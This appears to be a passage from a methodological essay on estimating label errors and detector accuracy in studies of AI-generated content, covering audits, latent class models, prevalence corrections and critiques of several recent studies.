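Better evidence doesn't exist for every item. Suppose the auditors cannot settle ten of the 50 "human" items. If all ten are human-made, the sensitivity is still 71%. If all ten are AI-generated, the coders missed 12 in 50, which scales to 216 items in the collection, and the sensitivity is 29%. Dropping the ten amounts to assuming that they resemble the other 40. The Begg and Greenes correction makes the same assumption, that the chance of verifying an item depends on its label but not on its true origin. This assumption is doubtful here, since a photographer can usually produce an original file, while someone hiding a fake cannot.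 It is better to report the whole range and try to narrow it with more evidence.

Auditors may also check the two labels in different ways. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the reference test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. Doctors judged the other 74 by whether signs of a clot appeared later. Checking positives against a better standard than negatives makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. A team would make the same mistake if it questioned the makers of items labeled "AI" but only had another coder look at those labeled "human", because that coder would probably miss the same convincing fakes. The recheck by Chandra and colleagues also relied on a second person's opinion, so it could have missed the same errors.

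Even a careful auditor makes mistakes. *TamilEOT* (2026) is a collection of Tamil telephone speech with labels for whether the speaker has finished talking. One listener checked 197 clips. The labels were right for 99.3% of clips where two sources of evidence had agreed and for 93.5% where they had not, which gives 97.1% after weighting by the size of each group. But on three clips, all seven labellers had disagreed with the listener in the same direction, and listening again showed that the labellers were right.

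Three mistakes in 197 is 1.5%, about half the label error the audit was supposed to measure. Rechecking just the clips where the labellers contradicted the listener can only raise the measured accuracy, because clips that both got wrong are never rechecked. In the example of 1,000 items, a single mistake about a "human" item would change the estimated number of missed AI items by 18. Auditors should at least work without knowing the original labels, and a second auditor should check some verdicts that agree with the labels as well as those that don't.

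### Inferring error rates from agreement

Many collections contain too few items that anyone can verify. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a way to estimate how often people misclassify patients when nobody knows the right classifications. Their data included five anaesthetists' ratings of how fit patients were for surgery.

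The method treats each item's true origin as unknown and gives every judge $m$ a sensitivity $Se_m$ and a specificity $Sp_m$. Let $x_{im}$ be 1 if judge $m$ labelled item $i$ "AI" and 0 otherwise, and let $q_i$ be the current estimate of the probability that item $i$ is AI-generated. The calculation then runs in a loop.

1. Start with a guess for each item, such as $q_i = 1$ if most judges said "AI" and 0 if not.
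2. Treat the guesses as the truth, and calculate the prevalence $p$ and each judge's error rates from all $N$ items:

$$p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i, \qquad Se_m = \frac{\sum_i q_i x_{im}}{\sum_i q_i}, \qquad Sp_m = \frac{\sum_i (1-q_i)(1-x_{im})}{\sum_i (1-q_i)}$$

3. Use these rates to work out how probable the votes on each item would be if it were AI-generated ($A_i$) or human-made ($H_i$), and update the guess:

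$$A_i = p\prod_m Se_m^{x_{im}}(1-Se_m)^{1-x_{im}}, \qquad H_i = (1-p)\prod_m (1-Sp_m)^{x_{im}}Sp_m^{1-x_{im}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{A_i}{A_i+H_i}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the version for more than two labels. It recommends this version when annotators make different kinds of errors, because a majority vote gives every annotator equal weight.

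Suppose three judges label 1,000 items, 200 of them AI-generated, and each judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. On average, all three say "AI" for 103 items, two do for 98, one does for 214 and none do for 585. Scored against the majority vote, each judge seems to have a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 91%. Those figures are too high because each judge's own vote helped to decide the majority. One round of the loop brings them down to 81% and 90%, and further rounds settle on the true values. The model also gives each item a probability of being AI-generated, which is 78% for an item with two "AI" votes, whereas a majority vote would only label that item AI.

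*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) gives a real example in which three radiologists looked for thickening of the lung lining in the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. The table shows the share of cases each reader missed, scored by majority vote and by the model.

| | Missed, by majority vote | Missed, by the model | Standard error of the model's figure |
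|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 14.5% | 23.5% | 11 points |
| Reader 2 | 25.0% | 35.6% | 17 points |
| Reader 3 | 15.8% | 25.1% | 12 points |

The standard errors are large because the condition is rare. The model estimated a prevalence of 5.4%, or about 91 of the 1,692 men, so the data contained little information about missed cases. Labels for rare AI content would have the same weakness.

### How many judges it takes

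We can estimate error rates from agreement only if the votes supply at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. With $R$ judges, there are $2R+1$ unknowns, since each judge has a sensitivity and a specificity, and the prevalence is also unknown. The votes can form $2^R$ patterns, whose counts must add up to the number of items, so they supply $2^R-1$ independent numbers.

| Design | Unknowns | Independent numbers |
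|---|---|---|
| Two judges, one collection | 5 | 3 |
| Three judges, one collection | 7 | 7 |
| Four judges, one collection | 9 | 15 |
| Two judges, two collections | 6 | 6 |

Two judges labelling one collection are not enough to measure how often the labels are wrong. The two coders whose kappa was 0.44 both said "AI" for 10 of 200 posts, disagreed on 20 and both said "not AI" for 170. Perhaps 40 of the posts are AI-generated, and each coder catches half of them and never flags a genuine post. Or perhaps only about 9 are AI-generated, and each coder catches all of them but also flags about 11 genuine posts. Both explanations predict the same votes, so we can't tell from the votes alone which is right.

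Three judges are enough to estimate error rates for any number of labels, but adding labels adds unknowns. If the codebook distinguishes AI-generated, AI-edited and human-made items, there are 20 unknown rates to estimate with three judges, and Walter and Irwig warn that scales with more categories need larger samples. The analyst also has to assume that the judges do better than chance, because swapping "AI" and "human" in the solution gives another solution that fits the votes equally well.

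Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two judges are enough if they label two collections with different proportions of AI content. Suppose the same two coders label 200 posts from another source and each says "AI" for 50. If they catch half of AI posts and never flag genuine ones, they should both say "AI" for 25 posts. If they catch every AI post and sometimes flag genuine ones, they should both say "AI" for about 42. The number of posts in this second collection that both label "AI" therefore shows which explanation is right. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* states that, in general, $R$ judges need at least $R/(2^{R-1}-1)$ collections.

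*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the design's assumptions: prevalence differs between the collections, each test is equally accurate in both, and the tests err independently once the true status is fixed. Equal accuracy is hard to achieve with AI content. For example, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that AI content was more common in "deepfake" search results than in posts on sensitive topics, so prevalence differed as the design requires. But somebody who tags a post "deepfake" is not hiding that it is AI-generated, so the coders probably caught a larger share of the AI posts there.

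Another solution is to have the two judges also label some dated controls. Each judge's "AI" votes on those items measure that judge's specificity, which leaves three of the five unknowns to estimate from the votes on the main collection. In the example of the 200 posts, if the coders flagged none of a large set of old posts, they would almost certainly be missing half of the AI posts.

### Judges who err on the same items

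All these calculations assume that the judges err independently given an item's true label. Among AI-generated items, for example, knowing that one judge missed an item must not change the chance that another judge missed it. Judges can all have low sensitivity and still meet this assumption, but they violate it if they miss the same items more often than chance would predict.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 items are AI-generated, and two coders follow one codebook so closely that they always agree. They correctly label 120 of the AI items and wrongly flag 80 of the human-written ones. The third judge is a detector that is much more accurate than the coders and errs independently of them. The table shows the results the Dawid and Skene method would give.

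| | True sensitivity | True specificity | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each coder | 60% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Detector | 90% | 95% | 56% | 87% |

Because the coders never disagree, the model estimates that they never err. It therefore treats their labels as correct when it estimates the detector's accuracy, and the detector agrees on only 112 of the 200 items they called "AI". The model fits the votes exactly, so a test of fit would not reveal the problem. The estimated prevalence of 20% is correct only because the coders' misses and false positives happen to cancel out.

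Real coders sometimes disagree, so the distortion is smaller, but it usually goes in the same direction. Walter and Irwig report that positively correlated errors make error rates look too low, while the estimated prevalence can be too high or too low. They also say that an accurate judge can look unskilled when the others share errors, and that this could explain the second radiologist's poor results. With four judges, the six spare numbers can be used to test whether the votes fit the assumption, but the test often fails to detect a problem, and a poor fit may have other causes.

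An analyst can usually predict which judges will err together:

- Two coders with one codebook look for the same signs, so beauty filters will mislead both.
- A coder who saw a detector's score may repeat its mistakes, and the model will then count one opinion as two.
- Two detectors from one company may share training data.
- A detector will appear to agree with labels that other detectors helped to decide, as with the audio labels of Chandra and colleagues.

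Members of the public can share errors too. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) studied a Reddit forum where people judge together whether pictures and videos are real. It lists as a limitation its assumption that members judge independently, and commenters on a public thread can read each other's verdicts before giving their own. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) studied paid online workers judging videos. Most of their errors were missed manipulations, and both accuracy and agreement differed greatly between two collections of clips. If the workers missed the same well-made clips, a model based on agreement would count those clips as real.

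Lin and colleagues banned their annotators from searching online. Such a ban keeps judges from copying the same fact-check, but they may still share an idea of what a fake looks like. It is probably best to combine judges who use different evidence, such as a coder who examines only the picture, a program that reads only the file's provenance record and a researcher who checks only whether the event happened.

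### Uses on AI-generated content

Researchers in human and animal medicine have used latent class models, such as Dawid and Skene's, for decades. So far, few studies of AI-generated content use them or a weighted audit. The most substantial is *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, which scored 5.1 million web pages with open detectors. It scored English pages with an open version of Pangram and with Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to language models. Its controls were thirty collections of pages from before 2022.

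Unlike most users of these models, the team tested the independence assumption. For pairs of detectors, it compared the number of texts both flagged with the number expected if the detectors' errors were independent. The resulting correlation is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two detectors always give the same verdict.

| Texts | Detectors | Number of texts | Flagged by both | Expected | Correlation |
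|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram, Binoculars | 1,769,938 | 5,278 | 5,422 | -0.002 |
| AI-generated English texts | Open Pangram, Binoculars | 2,891 | 1,670 | 1,512 | 0.27 |
| AI-generated English texts | Open Pangram, Pangram 4 | 2,891 | 2,004 | 1,818 | 0.43 |
| Texts written by people with AI help | Open Pangram, Binoculars | 258 | 88 | 83 | 0.18 |
| Texts written by people with AI help | Open Pangram, Pangram 4 | 258 | 234 | 225 | 0.56 |

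The false positives of open Pangram and Binoculars look independent, but the test pools pages of all lengths. Open Pangram's false positives are most common on long pages and those of Binoculars on short ones, so pooling could hide a modest tendency for both detectors to wrongly flag the same pages among pages of similar length.

The assumption that the detectors err independently fails on AI text. Open Pangram and Binoculars missed about 380 of the same texts out of 2,891, compared with the 220 or so expected if their errors were independent. When neither detector flags a page, the model therefore takes this as stronger evidence of human writing than it is, and the team expects its estimates to be somewhat too low. The team sensibly left the commercial Pangram 4 out of the model, even though it is the most accurate of the three detectors, because its errors overlap so much with those of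 the open version from the same company.

The agreement between the detectors contributes less to the results than the design suggests. On the web pages themselves, the model's estimates of Binoculars' sensitivity and specificity added up to roughly 100%, the same as guessing. Non-English pages had only one detector. Most of the information about errors therefore comes from the old pages, which measure specificity, and from labelled test sets, which measure sensitivity. Open Pangram's sensitivity on English test sets ranged from 66% to 100%. The team says it can't distinguish a change in sensitivity on newer pages from a change in prevalence without making an assumption. An audit of recent pages would help, but it would require establishing who wrote them.

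*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* also lacks an audit of recent texts. For missed essays, it relies on earlier studies that found few misses on text written entirely by AI. Al Mujahid and colleagues used the Dawid and Skene method itself, but to sort 35,361 code comments by the kind of help AI had given. Their only judges were two language models working on one collection, which is too few to determine the error rates, so they also relied on 400 comments labelled by people and on some prior assumptions.

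AI-edited items pose a further problem, because these statistical models usually sort items into separate classes, while the AI's share of a text can be anything from a corrected comma to every word. *AGORA* (2026) shows that when the hidden quality is a matter of degree, the Dawid and Skene method picks the set of classes that best fits the ratings. In the study of web pages, Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the documents in which a language model had written more than three quarters of the text, while the Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter of those in which a language model had written less than a quarter. Part of what the statistical model counts as error is therefore a difference in how much AI writing each detector requires before it flags a text. A team can reduce this part by stating how much AI involvement its label requires before it measures anything.

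## What wrong labels do to detector scores and prevalence estimates

A team that knows roughly how many of its labels are wrong can work out how much the errors distort its results. Those results are usually a detector's score on a labelled test set or an estimate of how much content is AI-generated.

### When a perfect detector scores 90%

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items and 100 of the labels are wrong. A detector that never errs matches the 900 correct labels and contradicts the 100 wrong ones, so it scores 90%. A detector that is right 90% of the time matches 810 of the correct labels. It also matches about 10 of the wrong ones by making the same mistake, so it scores 82%. With $A$ as the detector's true accuracy and $e$ as the share of wrong labels, and if the two kinds of mistake are unrelated,

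$$\text{measured accuracy} = A(1-e) + (1-A)e$$

This holds for tests with two labels. Unrelated errors lower the scores of good detectors and shrink the gaps between them, here from ten points to eight, but don't change which detector comes first. Anyone who knows $e$ can recover $A$, which equals $(\text{measured accuracy} - e)/(1-2e)$. For the second detector that is 0.72/0.80, or 90%.

Labels and detectors often make the same mistakes, however. A detector matches a label when both are right or both are wrong. If $s$ is the share of items on which both are wrong, then

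$$\text{measured accuracy} = A - e + 2s$$

The table applies this to the same 1,000 items.

| Detector | True accuracy | Wrong labels it repeats | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 100% | 0 | 90% |
| Errs independently of the labels | 95% | 5 | 86% |
| Errs independently of the labels | 90% | 10 | 82% |
| Shares half its errors with the labels | 90% | 50 | 90% |
| Shares all its errors with the labels | 90% | 100 | 100% |

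The last detector scores ten points higher than the perfect one. More generally, a detector can outscore one that is five points more accurate if it repeats wrong labels on an extra 2.5% of the items. When 10% of labels are wrong and $s$ is unknown, a detector with a measured score of 86% could have a true accuracy anywhere from 76% to 96%.

Labellers and detectors can easily make the same errors when they rely on the same flaws in the content. A labeller who finds nothing odd in a convincing fake labels it real, and so does a detector that looks for the same oddities. A better detector that uses some other signal would be marked wrong for correctly identifying the fake.

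The audio labels of Chandra and colleagues may have this problem, since some depended on commercial detectors, and so may their test of retrained models. They retrained publicly available detectors on 60% of their data and tested them on the other 40%. The same people labelled both parts under the same rules. If those labels sometimes confuse dubbed videos with lip-synced ones, a model trained on them could learn to call dubbed videos fake and be scored as correct for doing so in the test. The retrained models did better than the originals, and some of that improvement may come from learning the labellers' habits.

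### Does agreement set a target for detectors?

Chandra and colleagues based their target of at least 90% accuracy on the low rate of disagreement in their recheck. They add that detectors can probably do better, since direct contradictions between "real" and "fake" made up less than 2.5%.

Wrong labels lower a perfect detector's score, but disagreement between labellers shows how many labels are wrong only if the labellers err independently. If two labellers independently mislabel 1.1% of videos each, they disagree on about 2.1%, which was the observed rate, and a perfect detector would score about 99%. If instead 12% of the items are fakes with no visible flaws, and both labellers mark these as real and label everything else correctly, they never disagree, but a perfect detector scores only 88%.

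The rechecked sample also may not match the published set. The team describes it as a random 10%, but its 269 images are nearly 14% of the 1,975 published. The sample probably came from a larger pool that included items the team later removed as "unknown". If so, some of the disagreement concerns items that no detector had to classify.

A more basic objection is that the labellers had evidence the detectors lack. They ran reverse image searches, read fact-checks and compared clips with full-length originals. Two people who find the original photograph will agree that a copy is altered, even if the copy contains no trace of the change. Their agreement reflects the quality of the search, while a detector that sees only the copy is subject to the limit in Schnell's formula.

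The 90% may still be achievable. But the paper's conclusion that commercial detectors do not yet match the accuracy of forensic analysts compares two different measurements. The detectors' scores measure how often they agreed with the labels, while the analysts' figure measures how often two people who could search for evidence agreed with each other.

### Eighteen genuine images or thirty-two

A test set with few genuine items gives a poor estimate of the false-positive rate even if every label is right. The text of Lin and colleagues' study reports 18 real images among 232, but the true number seems to be 32. One model labelled every image fake and scored 86.21%, which is 200 of 232. With 214 fakes, it would have scored 92%. The videos have the same problem, with 27 real ones reported in the text and 32 implied by the scores.

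The study reports accuracy and a "false acceptance rate", the share of fakes that a tool accepts as real. The number of genuine images each commercial tool flagged can be calculated from these two figures. The table gives 95% ranges for the true rate.

| Tool | Genuine images flagged as fake | Measured false-positive rate | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI | 0 of 31 | 0% | 0% to 11% |
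| AI or Not | 1 of 32 | 3% | 0.1% to 16% |
| Hive | 1 of 32 | 3% | 0.1% to 16% |
| Reality Defender | 4 of 32 | 12.5% | 3.5% to 29% |

Reality Defender had the highest accuracy of the four, 93.5%, because it missed the fewest fakes and most images in the set are fake. It did worst on genuine images, although a gap of four errors could be due to chance.

Hive made only one error on genuine images, but its false-positive rate is still uncertain. It caught 81.5% of the fakes. In a population where 5% of images are fake, between 21% and 98% of its flags would be right, depending on where its true false-positive rate falls in the range. If there really were only 18 genuine images, one error among them would mean the rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 27%. To rule out a false-positive rate above 1%, a tool would have to classify about 300 genuine images without a mistake.

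Label errors do the most damage in the smaller group. If a share $m$ of the images labelled "real" are actually fakes, a detector with sensitivity $Se$ and a true false-positive rate $f$ will appear to have a rate of

$$(1-m)f + m \cdot Se$$

Suppose two of the 32 items labeled real are fakes, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a true false-positive rate of 2%. Its expected measured false-positive rate is 7.5%, nearly four times the true rate. Two wrong labels among the 200 fakes would change its measured sensitivity by less than a percentage point.

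The paper also misreads its own measure in places. Hive's false acceptance rate of 65.96% on videos means that it accepted 93 of 141 fake videos as real, but the paper takes the rate as a sign that Hive tends to call real videos fake. By the same arithmetic, Hive flagged only three of the 32 real videos as fake.

### From a count of flags to an estimate

A monitor that knows a detector's error rates can correct its count of flags. With prevalence $p$, sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$ as before, the flagged share is

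$$q = p \cdot Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for screening tests:

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Suppose a detector flags 12% of a collection. The table shows the corrected share of AI items, in per cent, under different error rates.

| Specificity | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
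| 99% | 18.6 | 13.9 | 11.7 |
| 97% | 15.8 | 11.7 | 9.8 |
| 95% | 12.7 | 9.3 | 7.8 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 88% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a sensitivity of 80%, lowering the specificity from 97% to 90% cuts the estimated AI-generated share from 11.7% to 2.9%. At 88% specificity, false positives alone would explain every flag. Below that, the formula gives a negative share, so the assumed specificity is wrong for this collection.

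As with single flags, specificity matters more than sensitivity when most items are human-made. With $J = Se + Sp - 1$, a one-point error in specificity moves the estimate by about $(1-p)/J$ points, and a one-point error in sensitivity moves it by about $p/J$ points. At 97% and 80%, these shifts are 1.15 and 0.15 points.

The specificity is an estimate. If a detector flagged six of 200 old texts, the measured specificity is 97%, but the true false-positive rate could be from 1.1% to 6.4%. The corrected share then ranges from 7.6% to 13.8%, which doesn't account for the possibility that the old texts differ from the new ones.

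### Research papers and newspapers

Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, used this correction on scientific papers. The preprint server arXiv had stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science, citing a large number of AI-generated ones, and the researchers wanted to know whether such papers contained more AI text. They analyzed titles and abstracts with Alpha, which estimates the AI share of a whole collection from how often certain adjectives occur, and Pangram, which labels each abstract.

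The researchers tested both Pangram and Alpha on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. Pangram flagged none, but Alpha estimated that 13.1% of the review papers and 1.9% of the other papers were AI-generated. The researchers treated these figures as false-positive rates and corrected each group by its own rate. Alpha's corrected estimates for 2025 are that 28.2% of review papers and 18.9% of other papers are AI-generated.

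They also assumed that Alpha misses no AI text, which removes sensitivity from the formula. If Alpha misses 20% of AI text, the 28.2% estimate becomes 37%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* says the study corrected Pangram's labels for both false positives and false negatives, but the correction applies only to Alpha and only to false positives.

Pangram's uncorrected figures are higher than Alpha's for 2025, at 43.3% of reviews and 23.3% of the rest, but lower for 2023. Error rates may have changed as new models appeared, or the methods may count different things. Elazar and Antoniak counted an abstract as AI-generated even if Pangram labeled it only "possibly AI". When they ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 57.9% of those papers, so an "AI-generated paper" in this study is often a paper with an AI-assisted abstract.

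The main conclusion still holds. There were about 12 times as many other papers as reviews in 2025, so most of the AI-assisted papers were not reviews under either method.

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram on 186,507 online articles that 1,528 American newspapers had published between June and September 2025. It labelled 5.2% AI-generated and another 4% mixed, about 9.1% in total. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports these figures without correcting them for wrong labels. Three of the researchers had run the experiment with expert readers, and others work for Pangram's maker.

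Leaving out the correction is less serious here than it would have been with Alpha. The paper cites an independent test that found a false-positive rate of 0.08% for Pangram, which would make about 140 of the roughly 17,000 flags wrong. Missed articles have a larger effect. If Pangram catches 97% of AI articles, the corrected share is 9.3%, and if it catches 78%, close to what Desai and colleagues found for mixed texts, it is 11.6%. The 9.1% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, provided that Pangram doesn't wrongly flag local news more often than it did the tested material.

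The team also compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles, of which Pangram had labelled half human and half AI-generated. GPTZero's labels matched Pangram's on 98.4% of the articles labelled human and 78.4% of those labelled AI-generated. If those rates held across the whole collection, GPTZero would have flagged about 8.6% of articles, close to Pangram's total, even though about a sixth of its flags would be on articles Pangram had labelled human.

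### The estimate for the web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* is the most careful of the three. The team sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies large parts of the web every few weeks. They used 71 of these copies, made between January 2019 and August 2026, and kept pages with at least 500 characters of main text. They counted a page as AI-generated if a language model wrote its text or revised a person's draft.

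For each copy, the team chose 20,000 websites, oversampling heavily linked ones, and scored a sample of pages from each site with open Pangram and Binoculars.

The team used a Bayesian model instead of putting the error rates from its old pages and labelled test sets straight into the Rogan-Gladen formula. The model starts with a plausible range for every unknown and narrows the ranges together until they fit the data. The unknowns include the AI share of each kind of page and each detector's error rates, so uncertainty about the errors widens the range around the final estimate. False-positive rates can vary with language, length, type of web address and how heavily other sites link to a site, and each detector's error rates can shift once after 2021. The team then reweighted the results to match the actual mix of pages in each copy.

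An estimated 23.6% of pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, with a range of 22.9% to 24.4%. The raw count of flagged pages would have been badly misleading in the early years. Open Pangram flagged 1,593 (7.9%) of 20,100 pages from before 2022, when ChatGPT did not yet exist, while the commercial Pangram 4 flagged only two of them. The paper's chart of the raw count also leaves out the reweighting, so the gap between its two lines reflects the mix of sampled pages as well as detector errors.

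The prevalence estimate also depended on the choice of benchmarks. Open Pangram's developers had trained it on part of one benchmark, and its results there were almost perfect. Including that benchmark would have raised the detector's measured sensitivity on fully AI-generated English text from 72.5% to 89.9% and lowered the prevalence estimate by roughly a fifth.

The published range is narrow because it depends on one assumption about how the detectors changed. The team refitted the model in 16 other ways, with these results for August 2026:

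| Version of the model | Estimated share of pages |
|---|---|
| Published version | 23.6% |
| 14 variants that keep the single shift and let prevalence change over time | 22.3% to 24.2% |
| No shift in the detectors after 2021 | 27.7% |
| No change in prevalence over time | 5.2% |

The last two fit the data much worse, so the team had good reason to reject them. In a small pilot, the team let specificity drift gradually instead of shifting once, and the final estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift the model allowed. This result is harder to dismiss because both versions fitted the pilot data about equally well. A rise in flags after 2021 can mean more AI text or more false positives on human text, and distinguishing the two requires recent pages of known origin.

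A quarter of the web is still a reasonable central estimate. For a drop in specificity to halve it, human writing would have to have started triggering the detector far more often within about three years. People do pick up chatbots' habits, but probably not that fast. The model's assumption that the two detectors miss AI pages independently also pushes the estimate down, as does counting any early machine text as a false positive. Even so, the 1.5-point range doesn't cover the full uncertainty.

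The estimate also depends on which pages it includes. By the paper's calculation, the same detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English-language captures without the text extraction. According to the paper, this range "brackets" the 10% that Pew Research Center reported from a raw count of English pages, but 10% is below the range.

### False differences between groups

Journalists and policymakers often care less about a total than about who uses AI more. Writing $f$ for a group's false-positive rate, its flagged share is $q = f + pJ$, so the difference between two groups is

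$$q_1 - q_2 = (f_1 - f_2) + (p_1 J_1 - p_2 J_2)$$

If a detector has the same error rates in both groups, the first bracket is zero and the measured difference is the real difference multiplied by $J$. If its error rates differ between the groups, it can show a difference between two groups that use AI equally, or hide a real one.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* measured how much false-positive rates vary on English-only pages from before 2022. Its figures are the percentage of pages flagged, and nearly every flag is wrong.

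| Pages | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| .com addresses | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| .edu addresses | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| Most heavily linked sites | 7.9 | 3.8 |
| Least linked sites | 2.7 | 2.9 |

A researcher using Open Pangram would have concluded that companies used AI more than universities, and one using Binoculars the reverse, when neither group was using it to any extent. Errors of this size are much too small to explain the gap between the corrected 2026 figures, which are 29.5% for .com and 6.1% for .edu.

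Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5% of old bilingual pages, against 4.5% of old English-only pages. The team estimates that 20.2% of bilingual pages and 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI text in August 2026. With those false-positive rates and a sensitivity of 72.5%, Open Pangram would flag about 37% of the bilingual pages and 27% of the English-only ones, so the raw flag rates would wrongly suggest that AI text was more common on bilingual pages.

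Missed items can also distort a comparison. Open Pangram caught only 36% of non-English AI text in the benchmark, so a raw comparison would exaggerate how far English is ahead. The corrected figure for pages without English is 17.0%, but it ranges from 13.3% to 18.4% across the model variants that fit reasonably well, while the English-only figure barely changes. The estimate for pages without English is also uncertain because only one detector scored them, the benchmark's AI text came from 2023 models, and more than half of the pages were in languages that no validation set covered. English-only pages seem to contain more AI text, but the ratio could be anywhere from 1.8 to 2.5.

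In the arXiv study, working backwards from Elazar and Antoniak's formula gives uncorrected Alpha estimates for 2025 of about 38% for reviews and 20% for other papers. Correcting by group cuts the gap between them from 17 points to 9. Using a single false-positive rate for all papers would have left most of the false part of the gap in place.

The grouping can be wrong too. Elazar and Antoniak used a language model to identify reviews. On 140 papers labelled by hand, it found 52 of the 57 reviews and wrongly classed four of the 83 other papers as reviews. It classed only 7.9% of 2025 papers as reviews. If it wrongly included other papers at the same rate there, fewer than half of the papers it classed as reviews would be reviews, and the real difference between the groups would be larger than the measured one. The rate may be lower in practice, because the researchers had picked the test papers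 by keyword and half of them contained words such as "survey" or "overview".

Russell and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 8.0% of English-language newspaper articles and 31.0% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. If AI use were 8% in both groups, Pangram would have to flag about a quarter of human-written articles in other languages to produce this gap. The reported false positive rates are at most 0.1%, so false positives are an unlikely explanation.

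The team also tested whether machine translation triggers Pangram. It translated 300 English articles into 12 languages, and Pangram's verdict stayed the same 83.2% of the time. The verdicts that changed went from AI to human far more often than the reverse. This makes the gap more credible, but it doesn't show what newspapers are using AI for. If an outlet has a chatbot translate a reporter's English article into Spanish, readers would disagree about whether the result is AI-generated news.

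Political comparisons need the same care. In the audit by Dutta and colleagues, some detectors flagged comments written before GPT-2 at quite different rates in the Democratic and Republican forums.

Comparing years is also a comparison between groups. The share of long pages in the web samples rose from 49% to 54%, and detectors generally catch more AI text in long passages, so flags would have risen a little even if nothing else had changed. New generators can instead reduce the number of flags. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* describes a study by Graphite that found a roughly stable AI share among new English articles from early 2025 to early 2026. Graphite corrected for false positives but not for misses, so the share may have stopped growing, or the detector may have missed more articles as writers switched to newer models.

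### Combining a few trusted labels with many flags

The Rogan-Gladen formula works only if error rates measured elsewhere also hold for the collection under study. Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, avoids that assumption by measuring the detector's errors on the collection itself. It needs trusted labels for a small random sample and the detector's verdicts for every item.

Let $f_i$ be 1 if the detector flags item $i$ and 0 if not. For the $n$ sampled items, let $y_j$ be 1 if the trusted label is "AI" and 0 if it is "human". With $N$ items in the collection,

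$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - f_j)$$

The first term is the raw flagged share. The second is the average correction, which adds the AI items the detector missed and subtracts the human items it flagged.

Suppose a detector flags 12% of 100,000 articles. Researchers establish the origin of 500 articles chosen at random and find that the detector missed 10 AI articles and wrongly flagged 15 human ones. The correction is $(10-15)/500$, or minus one percentage point, so the estimate is 11%. Its margin of error is about 2.0 points, compared with 2.7 points for an estimate from the 500 checked articles alone. Without the detector, researchers would have to check nearly 500 more articles to get the same 2.0-point margin.

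The gain depends on the detector being fairly accurate. If it had been wrong on 75 of the 500 articles, the margin would have been wider than without the detector. Later versions of the method handle this by giving a weak detector less weight.

Biased flags do no harm, but biased trusted labels do. The method has three requirements:

- The sample must be random, or the researchers must know each item's chance of selection. Articles whose writers volunteered their draft histories would not do.
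- Nobody may have trained or adjusted the detector on the sampled items, because it would then look better on them than on the rest.
- The trusted labels must be right. If coders saw the detector's verdicts and went along with them, the correction would be close to zero and the estimate would merely repeat the raw count with a misleadingly small margin of error.

The last requirement makes the method hard to use for AI content. If the researchers cannot determine the origin of 50 of the 500 articles, the estimate could move by ten points depending on how they label those 50, far more than the two-point margin. None of the three prevalence studies had trusted labels for recent items.

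Comparing groups requires more labels. Splitting 500 labels evenly among five languages leaves 100 for each, and a language in which AI text is rare may have only a handful of AI items in its sample.

Where checking is possible, it takes less work to start with the corrected total and add trusted labels in the groups that matter most. For the web study, a few hundred recent non-English pages of known origin would probably reduce the uncertainty more than another million detector flags.

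### What to publish with the labels

Some of the problems above were found only because the researchers published enough detail for others to recalculate their results. Lin and colleagues' mismatch between 18 and 32 real images can be seen in the scores. Elazar and Antoniak's estimated numbers of AI papers for 2025 correspond to 39% of reviews and 19% of other papers, but their text gives 43.3% and 23.3%. Printing the counts beside every percentage would have made both discrepancies easier to catch before publication.

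Anyone releasing a labelled data set should include:

- the definition of each label, with a decision on AI-edited items, machine translation and edits by hand;
- the evidence behind each label, and the name and version of any detector that contributed to it;
- every coder's original label, and the number of items removed as unclear at each stage;
- the estimated error rate of each label separately, with its range and the way the team measured it;
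- the number of AI and human-made items in every language, length or topic group that users might compare.

Reports should give each detector's score twice, once on all items and once without the items whose labels depended on a detector. If one company's detector scores much lower the second time, that would suggest it shares errors with the labels. False-positive rates are best given as counts, such as "1 of 32", because "3.1%" alone doesn't show how small the sample was.

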